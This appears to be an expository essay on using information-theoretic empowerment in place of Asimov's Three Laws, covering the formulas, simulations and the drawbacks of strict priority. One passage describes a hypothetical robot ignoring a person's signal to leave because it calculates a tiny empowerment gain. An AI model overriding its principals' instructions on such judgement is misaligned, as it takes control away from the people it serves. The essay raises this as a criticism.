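# Asimov's ordered Three Laws as a precedent for ranking human over robot empowerment

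## Asimov's ranked laws and the measure called empowerment

The American writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his fiction Three Laws of Robotics. In order of priority, the laws require a robot to keep humans safe, obey them and preserve itself. Empowerment is a quantity from information theory, the mathematical study of communication, that measures how much an agent (such as an animal, person or robot) can affect the world it perceives. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed replacing each law with a different form of empowerment and considered whether the three forms should keep the laws' order.

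Anyone who wants a robot to put people's capacity to act ahead of its own must make the same decision. It helps to know what kind of ranking Asimov wrote and what kind of number it would have to apply to.

### The laws and their exception clauses

Asimov first stated the three laws together in "Runaround", a story about a robot whose orders lead it into danger, published in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. The First Law had appeared alone ten months earlier, in "Liar!", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. Asimov credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with the laws, but Campbell said Asimov already had them in his head and only needed to write them down.

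The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to stand by while one comes to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The Third requires it to preserve itself, as long as this "does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

Those two subordinate clauses rank the laws. Without them, the laws would be three duties with no rule for settling conflicts, since numbering the duties does not establish which takes precedence. With the clauses, obedience yields to human safety, and self-preservation yields to both. The First Law has no such clause, so it takes precedence over the other two.

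Suppose an owner orders a robot to walk into a fire. The Third Law requires the robot to protect itself, but not when this conflicts with an order, so the robot walks in. If the owner orders it to push a neighbour into the fire, the robot must refuse, because the Second Law exempts orders that conflict with the First. If the robot could save a child from the fire, the First Law requires it to go in without being ordered to, and even if ordered to stay out. As worded, the higher law prevails in any conflict, regardless of how bad the harm is, how much the order matters or what the robot cost.

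Roger Clarke, who examined the laws with working engineers in mind, observed that they appear to secure humans' continued dominion over robots, but that the stories reveal one difficulty after another. That dominion depends on the clauses that rank the laws. Without them, a robot with the same duties could protect itself at the expense of a human's safety and still be following a rule.

Asimov came to think that none of this was peculiar to robots. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, he explained in his 1964 collection *The Rest of the Robots* that people build safeguards into everything they make, including stairs, knives and steam engines, and that robots would have them too. He had grown tired of stories in which the creature destroys its maker. Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, credited him with nearly ending such stories.

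By 1981 Asimov was applying the laws to every tool that humans use. Salge and Polani sum up his three requirements as safety, compliance and robustness. A tool must be safe to use. It must do its job, unless doing so would harm the user. And it must stay in one piece, unless its use or somebody's safety requires its destruction. The exceptions therefore apply to tools as well as robots, and ordinary hardware is built with them. A circuit breaker puts safety above function when it cuts the power to a drill because current is leaking, perhaps through the person holding it, and a fuse destroys itself to prevent a fire.

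On this reading, the Third Law describes the robustness that an owner requires of a tool, which is not the purpose it seems to have in the fiction. A hammer has no stake in its own survival, but its owner needs it to last. A robot that had to apply the First Law as written would also need to understand "harm", a word whose meaning lawyers still argue over in court. Salge and Polani therefore set the wording aside and looked for a measurable quantity that would produce behaviour with the same properties.

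### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

The quantity they chose, empowerment, had been introduced twelve years earlier, in 2005, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. The paper objected that designers of artificial agents write a new utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, for each task and each body. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one function that would fit all of them. They noticed that very different kinds of striving put an agent in a position where it could do many different things if it wanted to. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, a person with money can take up more activities, and a strong player of the board game Othello looks for positions with many legal moves.

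Counting an agent's actions does not measure its control over the world. An agent with a hundred actions has no control if, as far as it can perceive, they all lead to the same result. *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, treats two results as different if the agent itself perceives the difference. The paper gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if judged by which page is open afterwards, but different results if judged by what the reader feels in each hand.

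Information theory already had a measure of the right shape. A sender puts a signal into a channel, and a receiver gets a signal that may differ from it. The capacity of the channel is the largest amount of information that the received signal can contain about the sent one. Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's actions as the sent signal, its later sensor reading as the received signal, and the world in between as the channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, in bits:

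$$E = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n ; S_{t+n})$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $A_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions that begins at time $t$, and $a_t^n$ is one particular sequence of this kind.
- $S_{t+n}$ is the reading of the agent's sensor after the last of those actions.
- $p(a_t^n)$ is a probability distribution over the sequences, that is, how often the agent would try each one.
- $I$ is mutual information: the number of bits that the reading reveals, on average, about the sequence.
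- $\max$ is an instruction to go through every possible distribution and keep the highest value of $I$.

Mutual information, $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A)$, is the difference between two uncertainties. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the reading before the agent's actions are known, and $H(S|A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference is large only when the readings vary a good deal and the actions account for the variation.

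The formula depends on a channel, the table of probabilities $p(s_{t+n}|a_t^n)$ of each sensor reading after each action sequence. This channel changes with the agent's situation, because the same step succeeds in a field and fails against a wall. In their survey of the method, *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore write $E(r)$ for an agent's empowerment when the world is in state $r$.

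The 2005 papers use a simple world in which an agent stands on a square grid and has five actions: a step in any of four directions, or no step. Its sensor reports which cell it occupies. When empowerment is calculated one step ahead, an agent on open ground has $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, because the five actions lead to five different cells and the sensor reading always identifies the action. In a corridor with a wall on either side, two of the steps leave the agent where it was, which is the same outcome as taking no step. Three distinguishable outcomes remain, so empowerment is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. In a sealed cell every action has the same outcome, so empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

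The corridor also shows why the formula contains a maximum. An agent that tried all five actions equally often would stay put three times in five, and its readings would carry only 1.37 bits. If it chose its actions so that the three outcomes came up equally often, the figure would rise to 1.58 bits, the highest any distribution can reach. Salge and colleagues show that when each action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Each doubling of that number adds one bit, so an agent gains as much by going from one possible outcome to two as by going from five hundred to a thousand. Klyubin and colleagues assume that all actions of a dead agent have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero without a separate rule for death.

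The sensor matters as much as the actions, because whoever specifies it decides which kinds of influence count. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid, let the agent push it, and computed empowerment over five steps. An agent that sensed only its own position had 5.93 bits in every cell, just as it would without a box. When the sensor also registered the box's position, the value near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, although the agent's ability to move things had not changed. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also represents the sensor mathematically, as a filter that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

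Noise lowers empowerment. On an icy floor, an agent that steps left sometimes slides right, so the reading no longer identifies the action. The more the outcomes of different actions overlap, the less we can infer about the action from the reading. If every reading is equally likely whatever the agent does, empowerment is zero, even when the ice carries the agent all over the grid, because none of that movement depends on its choices. The shortcut of counting outcomes doesn't work with noise, so programs usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which adjusts the distribution over actions step by step until the value stops rising.

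### Scoring a state by the options it offers

Empowerment is a number assigned to a state. Salge and Polani describe a greedy procedure for choosing actions with it. For each action currently available, the agent predicts the state that would follow and computes that state's empowerment. It then takes the action with the highest result. If an action could lead to several states, the agent uses their average empowerment.

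An agent can therefore value an option it never uses. In Salge and Polani's example, an agent might prefer to stand at the edge of a cliff, because there it could jump as well as do everything else. It would not jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a tortuous climb back up, since it would have less empowerment at the bottom. The agent uses the action distribution that achieves the maximum in the formula only to score the edge, not to choose what to do. With some noise, such as a gusty wind, the best position moves slightly inland, because the agent might now fall by accident.

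The same holds when a robot scores a person's situation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) maximises over human behaviour only to score the state, not to predict what the human will do, and the maximisation includes no variable for the human's goals. A robot could therefore rate a room with two unlocked doors above a room with one without knowing where the person wants to go.

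All of this requires the agent to predict the results of actions it has not taken. It does this with a forward model, which gives the probabilities of the next sensor readings for a given situation and action. Salge and Polani stress that the model need only connect actions to later readings over a short period, and need not describe the whole world. But every empowerment value that a robot computes is an estimate that depends on this model. If the model wrongly predicts that a fall off the cliff does no damage, the agent may step over the edge expecting high empowerment. Uncertainty about an action's outcome lowers the computed value just as real noise does, and the calculation does not distinguish an unpredictable situation from one that the robot has not yet learned.

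The designer also has to choose how far ahead the robot looks. This time horizon is the number $n$ in the formula, and Salge and Polani call it the central free parameter of the computation. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a closed three-by-three room scores the same as an agent in an open field, since each can reach five cells. At two steps, the agent in the room can reach nine cells and the agent in the field can reach 13. At ten steps, the agent in the room can still reach only nine, compared with 221 in the field. A short horizon can therefore hide a difference as large as imprisonment, since nothing beyond the horizon affects the score.

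But a longer horizon is not always better. The number of action sequences grows as $5^n$ on the grid, reaching nearly ten million at ten steps. Salge and colleagues point to a second problem, which faster computers would not solve. In a maze of a hundred cells, an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead can reach every cell from every other. All positions then score the same, $\log_2 100$ or 6.64 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. They named this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that they could find no structure in the world without first limiting themselves.

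Most work on empowerment, including the 2005 definition, also simplifies by treating the actions within the horizon as open-loop. The agent fixes all $n$ actions in advance and carries them out without observing what happens. Because people do observe what happens and change course, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened up to that point.

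### Ranking numbers instead of duties

The priority clauses in Asimov's laws apply when two duties conflict. Empowerment is a quantity measured in bits, and almost any two actions will differ by some fraction of a bit on each empowerment measure. A designer who gives a robot several such measures must therefore decide what it means for one to take priority over another.

Under strict priority, also called lexical or lexicographic order, the robot compares its options on the highest term first and uses a lower term only to choose between options that tie exactly on every term above it. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only to order words that share the first.

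With a weighted sum, the robot multiplies each term by a fixed number, adds the results, and chooses the option with the largest total. A high enough value in one term can then make up for a low value in another, and the fixed numbers the designer chooses determine how high it must be.

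## Turning each law into a quantity a robot can compute

Before ranking several empowerment terms, a designer must define whose actions enter each term's channel and whose perceptions come out of it. Salge and Polani start from a world in which one human and one robot each act and perceive. Two sets of actions and two sets of perceptions make four possible channels. They assign three of these to Asimov's laws and argue against using the fourth, which runs from the robot's actions to the human's perceptions.

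| Law | Measure | Whose actions | Whose later perceptions | Behaviour that should result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: keep humans safe | Human empowerment | The human's | The human's | Keeps out of the human's way, removes obstacles and threats |
| Second: obey humans | Transfer empowerment | The human's | The robot's | Stays where the human can affect it, responds reliably |
| Third: preserve itself | Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Avoids breakdown, tight spaces and unpredictable surroundings |

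In every row the robot uses the result to choose its own next action, so for the first two measures it must estimate what somebody else could do. Salge and Polani offer all three as heuristics that run alongside a robot's main job. They do not expect the measures to reproduce the exact behaviour the laws prescribe, and do not claim that the measures are enough to make a robot ethical.

### Human empowerment for the First Law

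When the robot computes human empowerment, it treats itself as part of the channel between the human's actions and the human's perceptions, as it would a door or a passing car. It can lower the human's empowerment by standing in the way or by moving erratically nearby, which adds noise to the channel.

Salge and Polani simulated a two-dimensional room in which a laser beam stops the human from passing but does not harm the robot, which can block the beam with its body. They placed the human close to the beam and computed human empowerment for each possible position of the robot. Human empowerment was highest when the robot was towards the right-hand wall, where it blocked the beam and the human could walk past. It was low when the robot was immediately around the human, because the robot's body was an obstacle. Farther away, it was the same everywhere, because the robot did not affect what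 the human could do.

A robot that followed these values would step into the beam without being ordered to and without estimating where the human wanted to go, but only if the human was near enough to cross within the time horizon. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge said the incentive grows as the human comes closer, as if standing next to the beam were a request to cross it.

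The First Law is a prohibition, which a robot satisfies as long as nobody comes to harm. Human empowerment has no level at which the robot has done enough, since there is nearly always another option to add. Salge counts this as an advantage. He recalled that in one of Asimov's books the robots end up putting people into some kind of safe container. They may be unharmed, but their empowerment is close to zero because they can affect very little. A robot that maximises human empowerment would therefore have a reason to let them out.

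But turning a prohibition into a quantity lets gains cancel losses. Suppose a person can reach four rooms, and the robot locks one of them and opens three others. The person can now reach six rooms, so their empowerment rises from 2 bits to 2.58, even if the locked room contains their medicine.

Empowerment does not capture harms that leave a person able to do everything they could do before, such as a painful scratch. Salge reported that a computer-game companion did not react when the player lost the first eight or nine of ten health points, because the loss did not yet restrict what the player could do. The measure can also miss slow harm. Salge and Polani expect their robot to stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit, but they add that it would need a far longer horizon to recognise that a restriction now can prevent damage later, which is the reasoning behind environmental law. The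 measure also covers only one person at a time, whereas the First Law protects every human being. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses how an assistant that raises its user's empowerment can lower a bystander's.

A deeper objection is that empowerment leaves out what people want to do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that the channel capacity Salge and Polani use has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* illustrates this with a numerical example. A human has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either make the moves towards the goals work, or block them and give the human a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal.

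With the board, the human can flip one switch or none at each of three steps. That gives eight choices per step and 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The paper counts whole histories rather than final states. With the goals available, the human can reach one of four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised human empowerment would therefore offer the board, and the human could not then reach any of the four goals.

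That example is contrived to make the two quantities differ. The same paper also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. In each environment, it compared the ranking of states by empowerment with their ranking by a score based on goal attainment. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So empowerment carries information about people's ability to get what they want, but a designer cannot treat the two as interchangeable, even in favourable conditions.

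For each goal a person might have, Heitzig and Potham's alternative calculates how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. It then combines the results into one number. This would rule out the switchboard. But the designer must supply a set of possible goals and a model of how people behave when they pursue each one, neither of which Salge and Polani's measure requires.

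### Transfer empowerment for the Second Law

Human empowerment gives a robot no reason to return to people once it is too far away to make a difference, and robot empowerment gives it no particular reason to stay near them either. Salge and Polani introduced transfer empowerment partly to stop the robot from drifting off. It measures how much the human's actions could influence what the robot later perceives, so a robot that keeps it high remains within the human's influence. They call this condition "operational proximity" because the robot need not be physically close. A robot can meet it from across the room by responding to a wave, but may fail to meet it at arm's length if it ignores everything the human does.

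In the first simulation of this measure, the robot responds to the human only through a safety mechanism, which shuts it down whenever the human is within a fixed distance. The robot's sensor reports its own position. If the robot is far away, it ends up in the same place whatever the human does, so transfer empowerment is low. If it is near the shutdown distance, the human can stop it by stepping closer or leave it running by stepping back, so its final position depends on the human. This produces a ring of slightly raised transfer empowerment around the human on the map of values. Salge and Polani used the shutdown as a simple stand-in for the more complicated ways a person might influence a robot.

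In the second simulation, the robot moves in the same direction as the human whenever it has a direct line of sight. Transfer empowerment is comparatively high wherever the robot can see the human and is not close enough to shut down. It is highest at some distance from the human, because a robot that might shut down at any moment copies the human's movements less reliably.

The two simulations correspond to two ways a human's action can affect what the robot senses. The human can change the world directly, for example by triggering the shutdown. Or the robot can perceive the human's action, respond to it, and then perceive the result of its response. The second route depends on the robot's own decisions, so the robot can improve it by reacting more consistently.

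Either direction of transfer would keep a robot close to a person, but Salge and Polani measure it from human to robot partly because only that direction rewards the robot for responding. In the reverse direction, from the robot's actions to the human's perceptions, one route of influence would run through the human's decisions. The robot cannot optimise those decisions, and people should not have to make their reactions more regular for a robot's benefit.

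Transfer empowerment is high for any consistent response to the human, however, whereas the Second Law requires a particular response. Take the grid from the previous section, where an agent has five actions, and let the human's action be a signal to the robot. A robot that copies every move ends up in one of five different cells, so transfer empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. A robot that reverses every move, going left when the human goes right, also has 2.32 bits. One that ignores the human has zero. If the robot copies the human half the time and otherwise picks one of the five moves at random, the value is only 0.55 bits. Systematic disobedience therefore scores as high as obedience, and both score far higher than obeying half the time.

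The same property appears in research on human-machine interfaces. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) point out that shuffling the keys of a keyboard makes it much harder to use but does not change how much information the keypresses carry about the typed characters, because each key still produces exactly one character. They therefore also rewarded an interface for consistent commands, assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. Across 540,000 recorded examples, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well users completed their tasks. This approach needs observations of people using the interface, which the calculation of transfer empowerment does not include.

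Salge and Polani think the approach can work even though the measure does not favor one reliable response over another. If a robot responds reliably, people can learn what each of their actions makes it do and use those actions as gestures. Over time they could build up a command language that nobody programmed. The robot would never have to interpret an order, which seemed the hardest part of the Second Law to implement. But the human would have to learn what the signals mean. Until then, a robot that speeds up when someone raises a hand scores as well as one that stops.

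### Robot empowerment for the Third Law

Robot empowerment is the original measure applied to the robot's own actions and perceptions, with the human treated as part of the robot's environment. A broken robot, like a dead agent, has no empowerment. In earlier work, simulated agents that had no stated goal and simply maximised their own empowerment balanced a pendulum and kept a bicycle upright, because those unstable positions leave the most control over what happens next.

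To see how a human affects this value, Salge and Polani returned to the room with the safety shutdown and mapped the robot's own empowerment. The robot cannot act within the shutdown distance, so its empowerment there is zero. It is also lower just beyond that distance, because the human might step closer. To estimate that risk, the robot needs a forecast of the human's movements. The simulation supplied this as 2,000 randomly generated paths covering the next three steps.

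They then changed only the robot's forecast of the human's movement. When the robot expected the human to head for the upper left, the region of zero empowerment shifted in that direction, and the contrast between good and bad positions became sharper. With the better forecast, the robot could stay close to the human on the lower left, which the human was moving away from, without losing much empowerment. A robot that tries to preserve its own empowerment therefore has more reason to keep its distance from people when it is less able to predict what they will do.

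A robot's empowerment covers more than the Third Law, which requires only that the robot preserve itself. A robot in a narrow corridor can satisfy the law, but the corridor restricts its movements, and an unpredictable person there reduces its control even more. A robot that maximised its own empowerment would move away from both, although neither threatens its existence.

The shutdown simulation also shows two of the measures in conflict. Robot empowerment begins to fall in the same area around the human where transfer empowerment rises. Both measures concern the same variable, the robot's position. If the human can determine which of five cells the robot will occupy, transfer empowerment is 2.32 bits and robot empowerment is zero, and the values are reversed if the robot alone determines it. Salge and Polani describe control over a shared variable as a limited resource. This gives them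 a second reason to measure transfer from human to robot, since rewarding a robot for its influence on what the human perceives would encourage it to take control away from the human.

Whenever the human's control over the robot comes at the expense of the robot's own control, the rule for combining the measures determines which takes priority. But a gain for one is not always a loss for the other. A human who repairs or recharges a robot increases the robot's empowerment, so a robot that expected this would have a reason to approach the human.

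### How far the tests go

Salge and Polani call these scenarios proofs of principle. The human was a point in a simulated room, and most of the results map what a robot would prefer rather than record what a robot did. An earlier physical robot had used its own empowerment while following a person, but did not compute the person's. Salge told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that the main obstacle to using the approach on real robots was the amount of computation needed to calculate channel capacity far ahead in a rich environment.

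In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a simulated robot for a test with human judges. The robot had to cross a space shared with five simulated people. Its reward combined progress towards its destination with the people's empowerment, which neural networks estimated one step ahead. The people took an average of 9.1 seconds to reach their own destinations, the same as when the robot was invisible to them and they never had to avoid it. When the robot used a competing navigation method without empowerment, the people took 10.7 seconds. The robot itself took 10.9 seconds with empowerment and 10.6 with the competing method.

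Thirty volunteers then each steered one simulated human across the robot's path and rated the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The robot trained on human empowerment received the highest ratings of the three methods they tried. This supports Salge and Polani's prediction that this measure keeps a robot out of people's way, at least over a single step and in a simulator. The experiment did not test transfer empowerment, and the robot's reward did not include its own empowerment.

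### What the designer has to supply

The formulas for the three measures are short because they leave much to the designer. The robot needs a way to detect humans and to know what each one can do and perceive. Salge and Polani accept that this is not trivial, but they argue that rough models could be enough and that, once a designer has them, the same principle applies in many situations.

A robot's model can overestimate or underestimate what a person can do. If the robot assumes that everyone can climb stairs, it may park in front of a ramp that a wheelchair user needs, because in its model the stairs lead to the same place. If it assumes that nobody can climb stairs, it may block the stairs for people who use them. In both cases a person loses access to part of a building, but the computed empowerment does not fall.

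The robot's forecast of what people will actually do mostly affects its estimate of its own empowerment. Salge's game companion at first assumed that the player acted at random and might shoot it at any moment, so it kept away from the player it was supposed to help. A robot that learns its forecasts from experience could start with the same problem. Until it could predict people, it would compute low empowerment near them and avoid the encounters it needs to learn from. Salge and Polani suggest that such a robot would need an organised period of socialisation, as animals and children do.

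Language-model assistants also need a model of the human. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method that, under some assumptions, trains an assistant to suggest text that the human would gain little empowerment from writing themselves. The method must estimate how predictable the human's next words are, and it uses a pre-trained language model for this because the real human's tendencies are not available. If a phrase is predictable to that model but a particular writer would have chosen it with care, the assistant may fill it in and take over a decision that mattered to the writer.

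The remaining choice is what each sensor registers. In Salge and Polani's two-dimensional rooms, the human's sensor registered only the human's position and the robot's sensor registered only the robot's, so human empowerment measured only freedom of movement. A robot with the same sensors in a real house could turn off the lights and disconnect the telephone without changing the value it computed for human empowerment, as long as the people there could still walk around.

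*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that empowerment measured through observations cannot exceed empowerment measured on the underlying state. The two are equal only if the sensor distinguishes all the final states that the agent's best mix of actions can bring about. A coarse sensor can therefore hide some of a person's influence, and the robot will have no reason to protect it. Van der Heiden and colleagues simulated a robot that represented each person's surroundings as a grid showing where other people were and how fast they were moving. The grid did not include furniture, and the researchers listed the effect of stationary objects as future work.

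A sensor can also be too detailed. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. If the human's sensor registers every particle, a robot can raise human empowerment by giving people control over where each one lies.

Sensors also determine whether the first two measures differ. Human empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the human's own perceptions, while transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from those actions to the robot's perceptions. If the human and the robot both sense the entire world, their perceptions contain the same information, so the two capacities are equal. Ranking the measures separately would then mean ranking one quantity twice. Real humans and robots have different senses, so the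 measures differ. In a simulation, it is often easiest to give every agent access to the complete state, so the designer has to restrict the sensors on purpose.

Salge and Polani wanted to keep the two measures separate because they expected a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment. A designer can check that the measures are separate by computing both in a range of situations. If they always rise and fall together, the robot may be counting its own responsiveness as the human's freedom. One test is to confine the simulated human to a small space while leaving the robot free to follow every signal, which should sharply reduce human empowerment but hardly change transfer empowerment.

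## Putting human empowerment strictly first

The most literal copy of Asimov's order ranks the three measures strictly, with human empowerment first, transfer empowerment second and robot empowerment third. Salge and Polani argued against this rule because they expected human empowerment to determine almost everything.

Let $H(a)$, $T(a)$ and $R(a)$ stand for the human, transfer and robot empowerment that the robot expects, on average, after taking action $a$. The robot prefers $a$ to $b$ if one of these conditions holds:

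- $H(a) > H(b)$
- $H(a) = H(b)$ and $T(a) > T(b)$
- $H(a) = H(b)$, $T(a) = T(b)$ and $R(a) > R(b)$

A program can apply the rule as a series of filters. It keeps the options with the highest human empowerment, narrows those to the ones with the highest transfer empowerment, and uses robot empowerment to choose among any that remain.

### How the top term silences the others

A strict ranking uses the later measures only to break ties in human empowerment. Empowerment is measured in fractions of a bit, so two options seldom tie, and the first filter usually leaves only one. Salge and Polani argue that some slight slope in human empowerment will always exist, so a strict ranking would maximise only the first of the three terms, "completely overriding the other measures".

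"Always" is too strong, as their own laser simulation shows. When the robot was far from the human, its exact position didn't affect what the human could do, so a lower-ranked term could have broken the tie between positions. Ties are also common in grid worlds without noise, where empowerment is the logarithm of a whole number. A person in a closed three-by-three room has $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits of two-step empowerment whether the robot is in the hall or the kitchen. A designer who tests strict priority in such a world may therefore see all three terms affect the robot's behavior.

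The ties would probably disappear on a real robot. Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long in a rich environment, so Salge and Polani list shortcuts, such as examining only a sample of the possible action sequences. Suppose two options leave the human with the same number of reachable outcomes, but the sample happens to include 200 for the first and 201 for the second. The computed values then differ by 0.007 bits, and a robot with strict priority chooses the second option. A robot that helps people also spends much of its time close to them, where its position really does affect what they can do.

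This matters even to a designer who doesn't care about the robot, because the human's influence over the robot is one of the lower-ranked terms. Suppose someone waves the robot away from a door, and the robot calculates that the person will have 3.01 bits of empowerment if it stays to hold the door open and 3.00 if it leaves. Strict priority makes the robot stay. Asimov's laws allow a robot to disobey an order only to prevent harm to a human, whereas strict priority allows it to ignore a signal whenever it calculates that doing so would leave the person who gave it slightly more empowered.

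Strict priority is also hard to express as the single score that many learning methods require. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued score can reproduce such a ranking when the quantities vary continuously. If such a score existed for human and robot empowerment, then at every level of human empowerment, an option with 1 bit for the robot would score higher than an option with 0, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps at different levels could not overlap, because any option with more human empowerment must outscore every option with less. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so each level would have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more levels than fractions.

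Computers round their numbers, so a program can get around the theorem. If it rounds human empowerment to the nearest 0.01 bit and robot empowerment never exceeds 10 bits, it can replace strict priority with an extreme weighted sum that gives the same ranking. The program multiplies human empowerment by any number above 1,000 and adds robot empowerment.

### Why Asimov's laws leave room for each other

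The First Law ranks above the others just as strictly, yet Asimov's robots routinely carry out orders. They can do so because the First Law is a constraint, which an action either meets or breaks. A robot sent to fetch coffee can do it in many ways without hurting anyone. All of these satisfy the First Law equally, so the robot can use the Second Law to choose among them. The inaction clause requires more of the robot, but only when somebody is in danger.

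Human empowerment is a quantity that the robot must make as large as it can. Among the hundreds of ways to fetch coffee, one will leave the person with slightly more options than the others, and strict priority requires the robot to find it. Asimov's order left room for the lower laws only because the First Law was a constraint, and copying that order literally replaces the constraint with a quantity to maximize.

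The contrast is sharpest when the robot knows what its actions will do. If it knows only the probabilities, the First Law also starts to work like a quantity to be maximised. One route to the coffee machine might carry a one-in-ten-million chance of tripping somebody, and another route slightly less. A robot that had to minimise the probability of harm before considering anything else would again find few ties between actions, and it might never fetch the coffee. The laws leave room for obedience only if the robot ignores small enough chances of harm.

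Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, suggests that an absolute rule might still be workable if it concerns a feature that many actions have no chance of possessing. He considers a ban on intentionally harming the innocent, since people might be sure of their own intentions, but doubts that it succeeds. For a robot, a rule about its own commands is a better candidate, because software can check with near certainty that it has not instructed the arm to exceed a set force, but cannot check in the same way that nobody will lose options as a result.

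### A hundredth of a bit against a robot

Two options show how much strict priority can give up for how little.

| Option | Human empowerment | Robot empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 bits | 4 bits |
| B | 3.01 bits | 0 bits (the robot is destroyed) |

The robot chooses B. Three bits correspond to eight outcomes that the human can tell apart and bring about at will, and 3.01 bits to about 8.06. The robot gives up all its own empowerment to increase the number of those outcomes by 0.7 per cent. It would make the same choice if the human's gain were a thousandth of a bit, or if option A gave the robot 400 bits.

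The gain may also not exist, because the robot compares estimates that depend on its forward model and on any shortcuts it takes. Suppose each estimate of human empowerment has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits, and that A actually gives the human 0.01 bits more empowerment than B. The robot will still rank B higher about 36 per cent of the time, and will then destroy itself and leave the human slightly worse off.

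More options make this worse. If a hundred options give the human equal empowerment, the highest of a hundred such estimates will exceed the true value by about 0.05 bits on average. The robot will pick that option solely because of the estimation error, so the error will also determine whether the robot survives.

The errors may also be systematic. Because unfamiliar situations score lower, a robot that puts human empowerment strictly first could wreck itself with a familiar action rather than take an unfamiliar one that is just as good for the human.

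### Strict priority under risk

Very small probabilities have the same effect as very small gains. Suppose the robot can guarantee the human 3 bits by destroying itself. If it protects itself instead, it keeps 4 bits, but the human has a one-in-a-million chance of losing all 3. The human's average is then 2.999997 bits, which is less than 3, so the robot destroys itself. Making the risk a million times smaller would not change its choice.

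Standard decision theory rules out this behaviour through its continuity axiom. Under this axiom, for any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, there is some probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. Here the human has 3 bits and the robot 4 in the best outcome, the human has 3 and the robot none in the middle one, and the human has none in the worst. Any risk of the worst outcome, however small, brings the human's average below 3, so the robot prefers the middle outcome to the gamble. Once the risk is zero, it prefers the best outcome. The robot is therefore never indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome, which violates the axiom.

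Dropping the axiom and keeping the rest of the theory gives lexicographic expected utility, which the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954. Martin Smith describes it in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Each outcome gets a list of values instead of one, and the decision-maker compares averages on the first value before looking at the second. This is the rule given at the start of this section.

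Lexicographic expected utility has one clear advantage over the cruder method of giving the top term infinite weight. In an example of Smith's, a doctor must choose among three medicines that would all cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and one in 100 million. If a death counts as infinitely bad, any chance of death is infinitely bad too, so the three medicines rank equally. Under lexicographic expected utility, the third correctly ranks best.

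Strict priority lets any risk to the higher value override the lower one. Smith imagines driving to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, with a one-in-100-million chance of a fatal accident. Most people would make the drive, but if lives take strict priority over headaches, it is wrong, and it would still be wrong if the painkillers were for a whole city.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, by Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), is the best-known statement of this objection. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) describes their central case. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Anyone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong has to decide how likely his innocence must be before the prohibition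 applies.

Huemer argues that every answer to that question causes trouble. If any chance of a violation is enough to forbid an action, almost everything is forbidden, since almost any action might break almost any rule. If a violation must be certain, the rule almost never applies. A robot's forecasts are never certain, so the ranking would then have no effect on what it does.

The remaining option is to set a risk threshold, such as one in a million, below which other considerations may count. Two actions can then each be permissible while doing both is not, because their combined risk exceeds the threshold. If a robot takes a million independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of seriously disempowering somebody, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 per cent.

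The designer could apply the threshold to the robot's total risk instead. Huemer objects that under this rule, a juror who had already helped convict one person on less than certain evidence would need stronger evidence to convict the next. By the same reasoning, an old robot would have to be more cautious than a new one in the same kitchen, and eventually it would reach the threshold and could do nothing risky.

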